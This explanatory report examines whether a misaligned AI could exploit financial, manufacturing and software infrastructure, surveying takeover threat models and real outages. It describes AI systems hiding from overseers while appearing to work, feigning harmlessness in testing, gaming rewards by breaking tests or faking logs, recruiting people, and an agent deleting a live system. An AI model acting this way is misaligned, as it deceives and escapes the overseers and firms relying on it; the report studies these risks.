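# Whether a misaligned AI system could exploit critical internet infrastructure in finance, manufacturing and software

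## What the question asks and how the three sectors depend on networks

Banks, factories and software companies depend on computers that exchange data over the internet or over private networks linked to it. These computers are critical infrastructure if their failure would seriously harm a society. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, lists energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and financial services as representative sectors. The list is illustrative and does not include manufacturing or software. The case for including them is that other firms depend on them, so a flawed program or a stopped supplier can halt firms whose own systems are working.

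Some AI safety researchers argue that a misaligned AI system could use these networks to do damage, take resources or gain lasting control. Such a system pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend and would not approve of. The concern is mostly about agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. Critics reply that defenders would contain such attacks and repair the damage, or that people using AI to carry out attacks are the greater danger.

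### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

A payment outage looks much the same from outside whether a criminal, an AI system or a broken disk caused it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes such causes by who, if anyone, intends the harm. In misuse, a user deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a fraudster uses AI to impersonate someone on a scam call.

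In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. In a hypothetical example from the DeepMind researchers, a coding system earns a reward each time the company deploys its code, so it learns to get code deployed rather than to write good code. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and check it less. Without any user asking it to, the system then inserts a flaw that later lets it release code without anyone checking.

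The researchers count a harm as misalignment when the reason for it lies inside the system or its training, so that examining the model could in principle reveal it, even if the model could not state it. When the reason lies outside, in a fact the system never received, they call the harm a mistake. "Knowingly" in this sense does not imply consciousness or malice.

An ordinary malfunction can stop factories without any AI involved. In August 2023 Toyota stopped its Japanese plants because the servers that process its parts orders had run out of disk space during maintenance. The backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way. Toyota moved the data to a larger server and restarted the plants the next day. It said no cyberattack had occurred.

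Failures of this kind are common. European financial supervisors counted 3,383 major computer incidents in the EU's financial sector in 2025, and only 10 per cent of them involved cybersecurity, according to the payments site NoCash. An outage alone is therefore poor evidence of an attack, whether by a person or an AI system.

Misuse and misalignment can also occur in the same case. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its own parameters out of the developer's computers, which the DeepMind researchers class as both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes cascades in which misuse enables misalignment. Reducing one risk can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably serves its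 operator will do so even if the operator has bad aims. They think this trade-off is avoidable in principle.

### Vulnerabilities, attack surfaces and two kinds of computer

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, quotes broader definitions that include weak security procedures and internal controls. By these definitions, a bank with flawless code still has a vulnerability if its staff reset passwords for callers without checking who they are.

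A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider could enter or influence it. The *attack surface* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary also includes points where an attacker could extract data. A company's attack surface includes its login page, the connection through which it sends orders to a supplier, and the update service of every program it has installed. An AI agent that reads incoming email adds another point, because anyone who writes to the company can try to influence the agent.

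Information technology (IT) handles data such as orders, invoices and account balances. Operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment, and NIST gives industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as examples. A wrong entry in IT produces a false record, whereas a wrong command in OT can move a robot arm or open a valve.

Infrastructure operators have traditionally kept their OT on separate networks for this reason, and Thapa and colleagues list that separation among the security assumptions that advanced AI now challenges. But a factory can also stop production while its OT works normally, because its IT systems no longer send instructions on what to build.

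### One car order

Suppose a customer orders a car from a dealer. The dealer's software sends the order to the carmaker, whose system works out which parts the car needs and requests them from suppliers. Each supplier's software schedules the work. The parts travel to the assembly line, where OT guides the robots and conveyors. The carmaker's bank pays the suppliers, the dealer pays the carmaker, and a government registry records the car so that the customer can drive it.

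A software failure at a supplier can stop a production line within a day. Toyota's *Resumption of Operations at Domestic Plants from March 2 (Wed.)* (2022) announced the end of a one-day halt on all 28 lines at 14 Japanese plants, which the company attributed to a system failure at a single supplier, Kojima Industries. Insurance Journal's *Toyota's Japan Production at Standstill* (2023) described that failure as a cyberattack that hampered Toyota's ability to order parts. The plants made about a third of the company's worldwide output in 2023. Toyota restarted them using a back-up network.

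The carmaker's own ordering system is just as exposed. In August 2023 a full disk disrupted it, and suppliers whose own systems were working had no usable orders to fill.

The effects of a failed bank payment appear more slowly. On 27 February 2025, a hardware defect stopped T2, the system euro-area banks use to settle large payments with one another, for roughly seven hours. Banks had instructions to keep queuing payments while they waited, according to Business Day's *Outage hits ECB's multitrillion euro payment system* (2025). T2 cleared some of these payments too late for the banks to process them on time the next day. Thousands of people in Greece and Austria received salaries, pensions or welfare payments late as a result, according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025).

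A parts supplier caught in that queue would very likely have kept delivering. The production line would stop only if the outage lasted until suppliers ran short of cash for wages and materials, which would take weeks rather than hours for most firms.

Finance in turn depends on the makers of equipment and code, because banks operate mostly through software running on hardware that other companies manufacture. The T2 fault lay in one component of a core storage system, according to European Pensions' *Pensions sector among least affected by major ICT incidents in 2025*, and it suspended securities settlement along with payments.

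The attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in August 2025 affected nearly every link in the chain. When managers discovered the breach, they shut down the company's computer systems worldwide. Production stopped for five weeks from 1 September, according to Eastern Eye's *Jaguar Land Rover production plunges 43 per cent following devastating cyber attack*. JLR built 59,200 cars in the last quarter of 2025, down from 104,400 a year earlier.

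JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on 25 September, shows that more than the assembly lines had failed. The company had only just increased its capacity to process invoices and still had a backlog of payments to suppliers. Its global parts centre was returning to full operation, and the financial system for selling cars to dealers had just come back. Autocar's *JLR begins pay suppliers it restarts IT systems following hack* reported that staff had registered new cars with the licensing agency by telephone in the meantime. Suppliers waited for their money even though the banks were working, because JLR could not process their invoices.

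The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber attacks, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*).

A loose group of cybercriminals first claimed responsibility for the attack, but by June 2026 investigators suspected Russians were behind it, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). The likely culprit changed over ten months even though all the suspects were human, so it may take at least as long to tell whether a misaligned AI system acted on its own or a person directed it.

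### Damage, resource gain and lasting control

In computer security, exploiting a vulnerability means making use of it. Saying that an AI system exploited a whole sector is a larger claim, and it can mean any of three outcomes.

Damage means that services stop, data disappears or equipment breaks. JLR suffered heavy damage, partly from its own decision to switch everything off. An intruder can cause this kind of damage just by being discovered, if the owner cannot tell which systems are still safe.

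Resource gain means that the AI system obtains money, passwords, confidential data or computing power that it can use. Computing power is especially valuable because the system could use it to run more copies of itself. Such theft may break nothing, and it works best when nobody notices. The T2 outage, by contrast, caused disruption across a currency area and benefited nobody.

Lasting control, as distinct from damage, means that the AI system can go on directing accounts, software or machines after their owners have tried to remove it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose that ability through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, and that they can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at higher ones. On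 this account, JLR lost control of car-making for five weeks but kept control of how to rebuild its systems, and the attackers never gained the power to make cars.

Chin and colleagues also summarise two earlier attempts to classify such losses. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguished domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, from incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want. He treated disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future, as a further case. Stix and colleagues proposed judging any loss of control by its severity and persistence. An attack can score high on severity and very low on persistence, so the financial cost of an outage is weak evidence of whether the attacker could have stayed.

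### Five conditions for an exploitation scenario

For a misaligned AI system to bring about any of these outcomes, several things have to be true together:

1. Skill: the system can find and use vulnerabilities, or deceive people, well enough to get past the defences of a real target.
2. Willingness to act: it takes harmful steps that nobody told it to take.
3. Access: it has a route to the target, either because it breaks in or because someone has given it permission.
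4. A useful effect: what it can do once inside produces the damage, gain or control in question.
5. Survival of the response: the result outlasts the defenders' efforts to detect, contain and undo it.

Thapa and colleagues use a partly similar scheme for infrastructure risk. Its five dimensions are new attack and defence capabilities, routes of infiltration, spread between systems, loss of effective control, and the capacity to respond. Willingness is not a separate dimension because the adversaries in their model are criminals, insiders, activists and states, who already have motives. A misaligned AI system's motive is disputed, and it need not be hostile. An agent meets the willingness condition if it breaks into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task. Agents have already entered real companies' systems that were outside the scope of their tests.

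How much each condition matters depends on the outcome. Survival hardly matters for a day's damage, because the harm is done before repairs begin. Stolen money has to survive attempts to freeze or reverse the transfer. Lasting control depends on survival more than on any other condition.

Two people who agree about the system's skill can still reach very different estimates for the whole scenario. Suppose both put the chance of sufficient skill at 90 per cent. If the first also gives each of the other four conditions 90 per cent, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the whole scenario comes to about 59 per cent. If the second gives those four 50 per cent each, on the same assumption, it comes to less than 6 per cent. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold because the conditions are linked. A more skilled system would find more ways in and would be harder to remove, so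 multiplying five separate estimates as if the conditions were unrelated will probably give too low a figure.

People on different sides of the debate emphasise different conditions. Those who expect a takeover stress skill and survival. A related argument is that firms will give AI systems the access they need in the normal course of business, which would make skill at breaking in much less important. Sceptics of large-scale harm doubt the useful effect and survival, pointing to backups, manual workarounds and quick repairs. Those who see people as the real attackers doubt that an AI system would be willing, and add that human criminals can supply the willingness without any misalignment. Two people might well agree that an AI system could break into a parts supplier tomorrow but disagree about whether it would try and whether the plants would be running again the next day.

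## The view that a misaligned AI could break in and gain lasting control

People who expect a misaligned AI system to take power usually reason in four steps. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with money, computing power and protection from shutdown. An AI system can get all of these through computer networks. The software that guards them is full of flaws. Many fast copies of the system could find and exploit those flaws more quickly than people could respond.

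Most of these writers are concerned with control over humanity as a whole, rather than over a payment system or a car plant, and they treat finance, manufacturing and software as means to that end. A reader can reject the conclusion that an AI could gain such control and still accept that the early steps would badly damage one of the sectors.

### Why most goals favour gaining resources

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because these improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis and credited Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the subject. The aims he listed are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring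 resources.

Suppose an AI system's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would still have reason to acquire money and computers, which would help it calculate more digits, and to avoid being shut down, which would stop it from calculating. Even a system with a modest goal may have reason to acquire resources. Bostrom gives the example of a system whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, as long as checking had no downside and it had no better use for the resources.

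Bostrom also named conditions that weaken the thesis. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or for one that competes with agents of similar power. Both conditions arguably apply to an AI agent that processes invoices for a bank, because theft would be risky and the bank's staff and other software could stop it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes harmful behaviour from power-seeking. He imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. This behaviour is misaligned and could be very harmful, but the system is not trying to gain anything. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to plan its electricity deliveries better, or resisted people's attempts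 to remove it from the grid.

He answers the objection that most people are not power-hungry by pointing to the effort that gaining power takes. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If he is right, weak network security both lets a misaligned system in and makes the attempt easy enough to be worth considering.

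Carlsmith's report offers little experimental support. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world, rewarding them only for hiding or finding. The players learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, because whoever controlled them tended to win. Carlsmith acknowledges that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the players were doing.

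In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He asked which choices rationality would favour for an agent with randomly selected desires. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve its present desires, which supports only part of Bostrom's list. Because developers do not pick an AI system's goals at random, neither the thesis nor this result settles what a trained system would do.

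Carlsmith allows that training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power, even when their goals are faulty. He doubts this would be easy, since such a system would have to keep overlooking a useful option that it could recognise. But he also lists this part of the argument among those where his own concepts are most likely to mislead.

### Reaching money and computers through networks

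In this argument, flaws in software give the AI system a way in, and money pays for computers and people's work. Factories matter because the system has no body and needs machines. Carlsmith notes that it could control an automated plant more easily than one that depends on human labour. Computing power helps with nearly everything else, because it lets the system run more copies of itself.

The evidence that networks are open to attack comes mostly from attacks by humans. *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a $624 million theft from the Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency service, that nobody noticed for six days. It also cites the Stuxnet virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. An expert told 80,000 Hours that professional security testers frequently get into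 their clients' systems, including those of banks and national energy grids.

80,000 Hours concludes from this that a highly advanced AI system could probably hack almost any system on Earth. The examples show that skilled people have broken into some very well-guarded systems, but not that every system can be broken into, since attackers choose their targets and failed attempts rarely make the news. Carlsmith argues more carefully that the outcome depends on how an AI system's skill compares with the defences of its time, which other AI systems may have strengthened.

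On this view, an AI's speed and numbers would tip that balance. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future system that a developer could run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, one copy could do five weeks of human work, the length of the Jaguar Land Rover stoppage, in roughly eight hours to three and a half days.

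Amodei adds that slow responses from the physical world or other software may hold such a system back. Speed would help most in searching code for flaws, where the system can do nearly all the work by itself, and much less in getting a machine part delivered. A defender who disconnects the system's server in time would also stop that copy, however fast it thinks.

### How capable the AI system has to be

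Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) assumes the most. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of its chapters, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

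In Bostrom's sequence, researchers first build a system that helps to improve itself. The system then takes over most of that work, becomes far more capable, prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and finally acts in the open. A system that can out-hack the whole world could certainly get into a bank, but it is uncertain whether any system could get that far ahead. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power; an elephant, for example, is far more intelligent than a mouse but has limited power over mice.

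80,000 Hours retells a story from the book in which a new AI system has to pretend to be harmless. It behaves well during testing because it understands that it needs to pass, so the researchers find nothing wrong and connect it to the internet. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness as a precondition of the argument, meaning that some systems must know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

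Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also assume a system far beyond human ability in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Whether such a system could take control depends heavily on how soon it follows systems of roughly human ability. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that makes a similar case, suggested that people usually fall behind within a few years once AI can compete with professionals at a task. Another replied that even a few years would change the argument for takeover considerably. AI systems about as good as people at programming and computer security would already be in use when far more capable ones arrived, and banks and software firms could have used them to find and fix flaws in their own software.

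Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), puts more weight on the concentration of AI in a few companies and systems. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three systems, about ten minds would decide almost everything. *AI 2027* assumes a single company has a large lead. If several developers stayed close in capability, a misaligned system would have to overcome rival AI systems as well as people.

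Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, assumes only human-level ability in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagines AI systems that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. His argument relies on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it.

Karnofsky assumes that developing the AI system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time for one copy. The computers used to develop the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares this with 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and expects the copies to earn money to run more copies.

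The result's reliability depends on the two inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate of the forecast he draws on. Changing only that input to the central estimate would cut the result to about 30 million copies. He says that using the forecast's central assumptions throughout would instead raise the result, because developing the AI would then take much more computing power. Either number of copies would be a formidable workforce if they all had the same aim.

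Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that people keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether those systems would win. His essay is therefore no evidence that AI systems would be willing to try.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith tries to estimate the probability that the whole argument holds, including that an AI would be willing to seek power. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, with 2070 as the deadline. The AI systems he considers outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. They need not be better than people at everything or improve themselves explosively.

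| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe versions is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
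| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for each premise. He had already called the number unstable in the original report. Optimistic inputs lowered it to about 1 per cent, and pessimistic ones raised it to about 40 per cent.

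For finance, manufacturing and software, the most relevant result is the 14 per cent probability reached after the fourth premise. It covers severe damage from AI systems seeking power, whether or not people later regain control. The threshold for severe damage is $1 trillion, about 400 times the cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (roughly $2.5 billion). An AI system could seriously harm a whole sector while causing far less damage than that.

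The first two premises mostly concern whether companies will build such systems. Someone who now regards both as certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, would put the probability of the catastrophe at about 10 per cent and that of the trillion-dollar damage at 26 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can make an estimate too low. Carlsmith warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and that they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent would reach at most 53 per cent for an argument with six steps, and at most 28 per cent if the same argument were split into twelve. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false, for instance if a company built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

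*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that listing what must happen for a catastrophe biases readers towards low estimates. The reviewer would rather ask what must happen for the world to become safe. Soares has similarly objected that the risk may be better described as many separate ways to fail. The choice of framing can change the estimate a lot. An AI system with five unrelated routes to power, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would have a 67 per cent chance of succeeding by at least one. In practice the routes would be related, since the same investigation could close several of them.

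In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online discussion of Carlsmith's draft, a commenter pointed out that a 5 per cent risk means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim has its own danger, because it can hide how many things have to be true together. That error makes an estimate too high. He tried to check for such effects by restating the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. In the report he also mentions that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

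### Karnofsky's scenario, step by step

In an appendix, Karnofsky offers a scenario, which he presents as speculative, for how AI systems could get from servers to lasting control, something a probability alone does not explain. In his main version, people have already built a huge number of AI systems. People could still shut down the few places that house most of the servers, so the systems need a safe base.

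| What happens | Sectors used | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A developer runs hundreds of millions of copies to do research and devise trading strategies | Software, finance | Very little, since the developer profits from it |
| Firms put AI systems into management, vehicles, robots and weapons, where they mostly behave well and wait for an opportunity | All three | How systems with different owners agree on a plan and keep it secret |
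| Copies find security holes in the company's servers and make it look as if they are still doing their jobs | Software | Why nobody misses the work they have stopped doing |
| They recruit people, who rent servers and buy property for them | Finance, software | How the payments get past banks' checks, and why no recruit goes to the police |
| The hidden base makes money, for example by trading, and buys more computers and factories | Finance, manufacturing | Whether the profits last when other traders use equally good AI |
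| It develops weapons and gets manufacturers to make robots that it can secretly take over | Manufacturing | How long this takes, and how it passes inspection |
| The base becomes too dangerous to attack, and AI systems elsewhere join it | All three | Why governments did not act earlier |

The AI systems here rely surprisingly little on breaking in. The developer supplies the computers, firms hand over the robots and vehicles, and the AI systems need security holes mainly to hide what they are doing.

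Hacking matters more in a second version, in which people have built only a few such systems. A single AI system breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a handful of people and earns money to rent more computers. From outside, this might look like a small investment firm renting servers. Karnofsky thinks any AI system able to find enough security holes would be a concern in such a world. But the system starts with far fewer copies in this version, so its success depends more on staying hidden while it grows.

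### From breaking in to holding power

An AI system that breaks into an account or machine can do whatever that account or machine allows until the owner disconnects it. To gain lasting control, the system would have to withstand changed passwords, frozen bank accounts and a police investigation.

Carlsmith writes that it is difficult to go from seeking power to getting and keeping it, especially on a large scale. Large projects need equipment that people would notice, such as a computer chip factory, which costs billions of dollars. He can imagine AI systems stealing money and seizing infrastructure in a series of worsening incidents, each of which people eventually contain. Even if AI systems caused $1 trillion of damage, he puts the probability of humanity permanently losing power at only 40 per cent.

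The usual answer to the objection that an AI system has no body is that people can do the physical work. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to get them to do it. Karnofsky adds that recruits could own the property and rent the servers in their own names, which would make the operation hard for the authorities to recognise. This answers the objection fairly well, since criminal organisations already get people to move money and goods for bosses they have never met.

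Relying on recruits works less well for anything large or long-lasting. A few recruits could look after a room of servers, but a car plant needs thousands of workers and a steady supply of parts. Jaguar Land Rover took five weeks to restart production after a cyberattack, even with its own staff trying to help. An AI system holding a factory against its owner would need similar cooperation from people who could report it at any time, and it would have to keep paying them from accounts that a court could freeze.

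Karnofsky would reply that the AI systems need to stay hidden only until they are strong enough to deter an attack, as some relatively small countries already are. He also rejects the hope that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, because they might cooperate against people. Cooperation seems more plausible if there are only a few minds running in millions of copies, as Kokotajlo describes, since copies of one system would probably share its goals. Having so few distinct systems would also help defenders, because a developer that discovered the problem in time could shut down or retrain all the copies it still controlled.

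It is very hard to tell from past incidents whether anyone would discover a break-in by a misaligned AI in time. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts people would detect, and to avoid those. A long period without serious incidents could mean either that developers had solved the problem or that the systems had learned to wait until they could avoid detection.

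Carlsmith notes that an AI system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. It might then not have to hide or fight, and its customers would have their own reasons to keep it running.

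## The view that AI systems will be given the access they need

Some researchers think a catastrophe is more likely to begin with people giving AI systems access than with hacking. They expect competition to push firms and governments into granting delegated access, or permission to act in their accounts, code or equipment. Eventually, few people would understand what the systems were running. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that sells useful services, which would not need to break into a bank or a factory because its customers would give it access.

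The argument turns on whether the systems would misuse their access and whether people could still take it back.

### Christiano's route to takeover

In his 2023 workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes what he considers the most likely path to AI systems disempowering humanity. He starts from a world in which nothing has yet gone wrong and AI systems run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most code, make most trades and manage most investment firms. People who still work in these fields rely heavily on AI advice.

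As people understand less of what AI systems do, they judge the systems by following their recommendations and seeing what happens. They also depend on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because decisions come too quickly for people to review. Christiano argues that the systems could by then take control if they all wanted to. He thinks they will have this ability even if things go well, but won't want to use it.

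He thinks they might want to mainly because of how developers would train them. A system rewarded for good results can earn the reward by doing the work or by corrupting the measurement. It might flatter the person judging it, write code that breaks the tests, fake the logs or tamper with a server so that nobody can investigate. In the extreme case, if AI systems disempowered humanity, nobody could lower their scores.

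Developers would penalise any cheating they caught, which could teach a system either to stop cheating or to cheat only when nobody could catch and correct it. Christiano does not know which is more likely. He also considers a system that has picked up some unrelated goal and performs well in training so that its developers will not change that goal.

In this world, other AI systems would oppose a single misbehaving system or alert people to it, so it would not be a disaster. The danger is that many systems will misbehave at once. Christiano compares this to a revolt, in which each participant obeys while it expects the others to put down a rebellion, and rebels once it expects them to join. A war or a few visible failures could change those expectations.

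He calls his conclusions speculative and puts the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent". He also thinks laboratory experiments will probably reveal the problem in advance if it is real.

### A gradual loss without hostile AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Economies and governments have always needed people. In the US, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Employers need staff, who can go on strike, and governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army.

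If AI systems did most of this work, employers and governments could ignore people more easily. The researchers compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. People might make fewer and fewer of the economy's important decisions, even if it kept growing and they became richer. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

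Governments could try to prevent this, but they would be under pressure too. A state that relied on people for defence or economic planning might fall behind rivals that gave AI systems more power. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence the rules.

The two accounts differ on whether the AI systems need hostile goals. Christiano's takeover requires systems with goals people would not approve of, and the systems must act on those goals together. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, the owners' incentives cause the harm, so it can happen even if every system does exactly what its owner asked. Christiano's earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019) overlaps with this second account. It describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure.

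If a bank's AI systems do what the bank intends but gradually stop serving its customers' interests, they are not misaligned. Gradual disempowerment is therefore an argument about access and gives no reason to expect AI systems to misbehave. But it would make misbehaviour more dangerous, because a system with unintended goals would already have access to the bank's operations, and few people there would know enough to notice.

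### How access grows one step at a time

Suppose an AI agent places 1,000 parts orders a day for a carmaker, and a clerk earning £25 an hour takes three minutes to check each one. Checking costs £1,250 a day. If the agent gets two orders wrong each day and each mistake costs £200 to fix, the checks save at most £400. The carmaker would be at least £850 a day better off without the checks, and its orders would go out sooner.

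If the agent could also make a £5 million mistake once every five years, however, the average loss would rise by about £2,700 a day, and the checks would be worth keeping if they caught it. But if such mistakes happen at random, a carmaker that drops its checks has about a 55 per cent chance of going three years without one, and during that time it would look better run than a rival that kept its clerks.

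People also get worse at checking when they rarely find anything wrong. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most are probably for safe, routine commands, but the company also sees the figure as a sign that users can come to approve requests out of habit.

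Anthropic has made automatic approval the default on several of its plans. It reports that automatic approval matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers using it deliver about 25 per cent more code changes. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells, and customers who chose the setting may have been more productive anyway. Still, the figures would give a manager a sensible reason to stop requiring manual approval.

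Access can grow even when the AI system stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's systems. The longest periods of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in a few months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The increase was steady and did not jump with each new model, which suggested to Anthropic that users' growing trust was part of the cause.

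At first, the carmaker can easily take access back by switching off the agent and asking its clerks to place the orders again. This becomes harder once the clerks have left and nobody has trained replacements. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills even before AI systems can do the work, because the firms expect automation. Jaguar Land Rover's staff could register cars by telephone after the cyberattack, but a company without a working manual procedure would have to rebuild one during the crisis.

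Few companies seem to have planned for even a change of AI supplier. Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and found that only 7 per cent of companies had a company-wide plan to keep operating during such a change, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

### Institutional compromise

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could use public information to detect AI systems operating beyond human control. It considers two threat models. In the first, an agent escapes its developer and gathers resources. In the second, called "institutional compromise", an institution gives an agent access to powerful systems, such as financial trading or energy grids, for economic or political reasons, and the agent exploits or mishandles that access, causing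 significant harm.

One example used to illustrate the model is an imaginary defence ministry that buys an AI system to manage military supplies. The ministry gives it access to stock records, purchasing, transport and budgets, and rushes it into use with little testing. The system pursues efficiency aggressively. It reroutes supplies according to its own assessment of threats and makes purchases that depart from what commanders intended. When officials question it, its explanations satisfy them but conceal how much it is deciding by itself.

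Over six months, the supply chain adapts to the system's choices, and overriding the system becomes disruptive. Then, during fighting, a disruption leaves important forward positions short of supplies. By the time the ministry discovers the weakness, it can't correct it quickly.

The system in this story is misaligned because it acts against its commanders' intentions, though it never seeks power for its own sake. It causes damage and gains something close to lasting control, because the ministry cannot easily do without it. The story depends on nobody noticing the problem for six months. Units that ran short in peacetime would complain, so the weakness would have to be one that appeared only under wartime demand.

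Bollinger and colleagues argue that today's AI systems already have the capabilities that institutional compromise requires. They cite an incident in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. A coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The incident shows that an agent with legitimate access can do damage, but not that it can hide its decisions or become too costly to remove. The researchers acknowledge that they have not validated their models against real cases, because nobody has confirmed one.

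A security team would struggle to detect this kind of failure because the agent only uses access it already has. The researchers suggest looking for indirect signs, such as purchases shifting towards fewer suppliers or budgets departing from the stated strategy.

### How much authority firms have given agents

Many companies now use AI agents, but far fewer let them make important decisions alone. The security company Salt Security surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and 86 per cent of their organisations used at least one agent, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives reported by Inc. Russia, only about 15 per cent described coordinated use of several agents at scale, while 42 per cent were testing a small number.

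Companies are mostly expanding their use of agents in low-risk, repetitive work such as customer support, IT and software development. Software is the furthest along, and Cisco wants 70 per cent of its products to be written entirely by AI by the end of 2027.

Estimates of how many firms let AI act without approval vary widely. In the Tata Consultancy Services survey, only 10 per cent of companies let agents make decisions across several business functions without human approval. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 managers at large companies. Depending on the type of AI, 54 to 59 per cent said their systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without approval.

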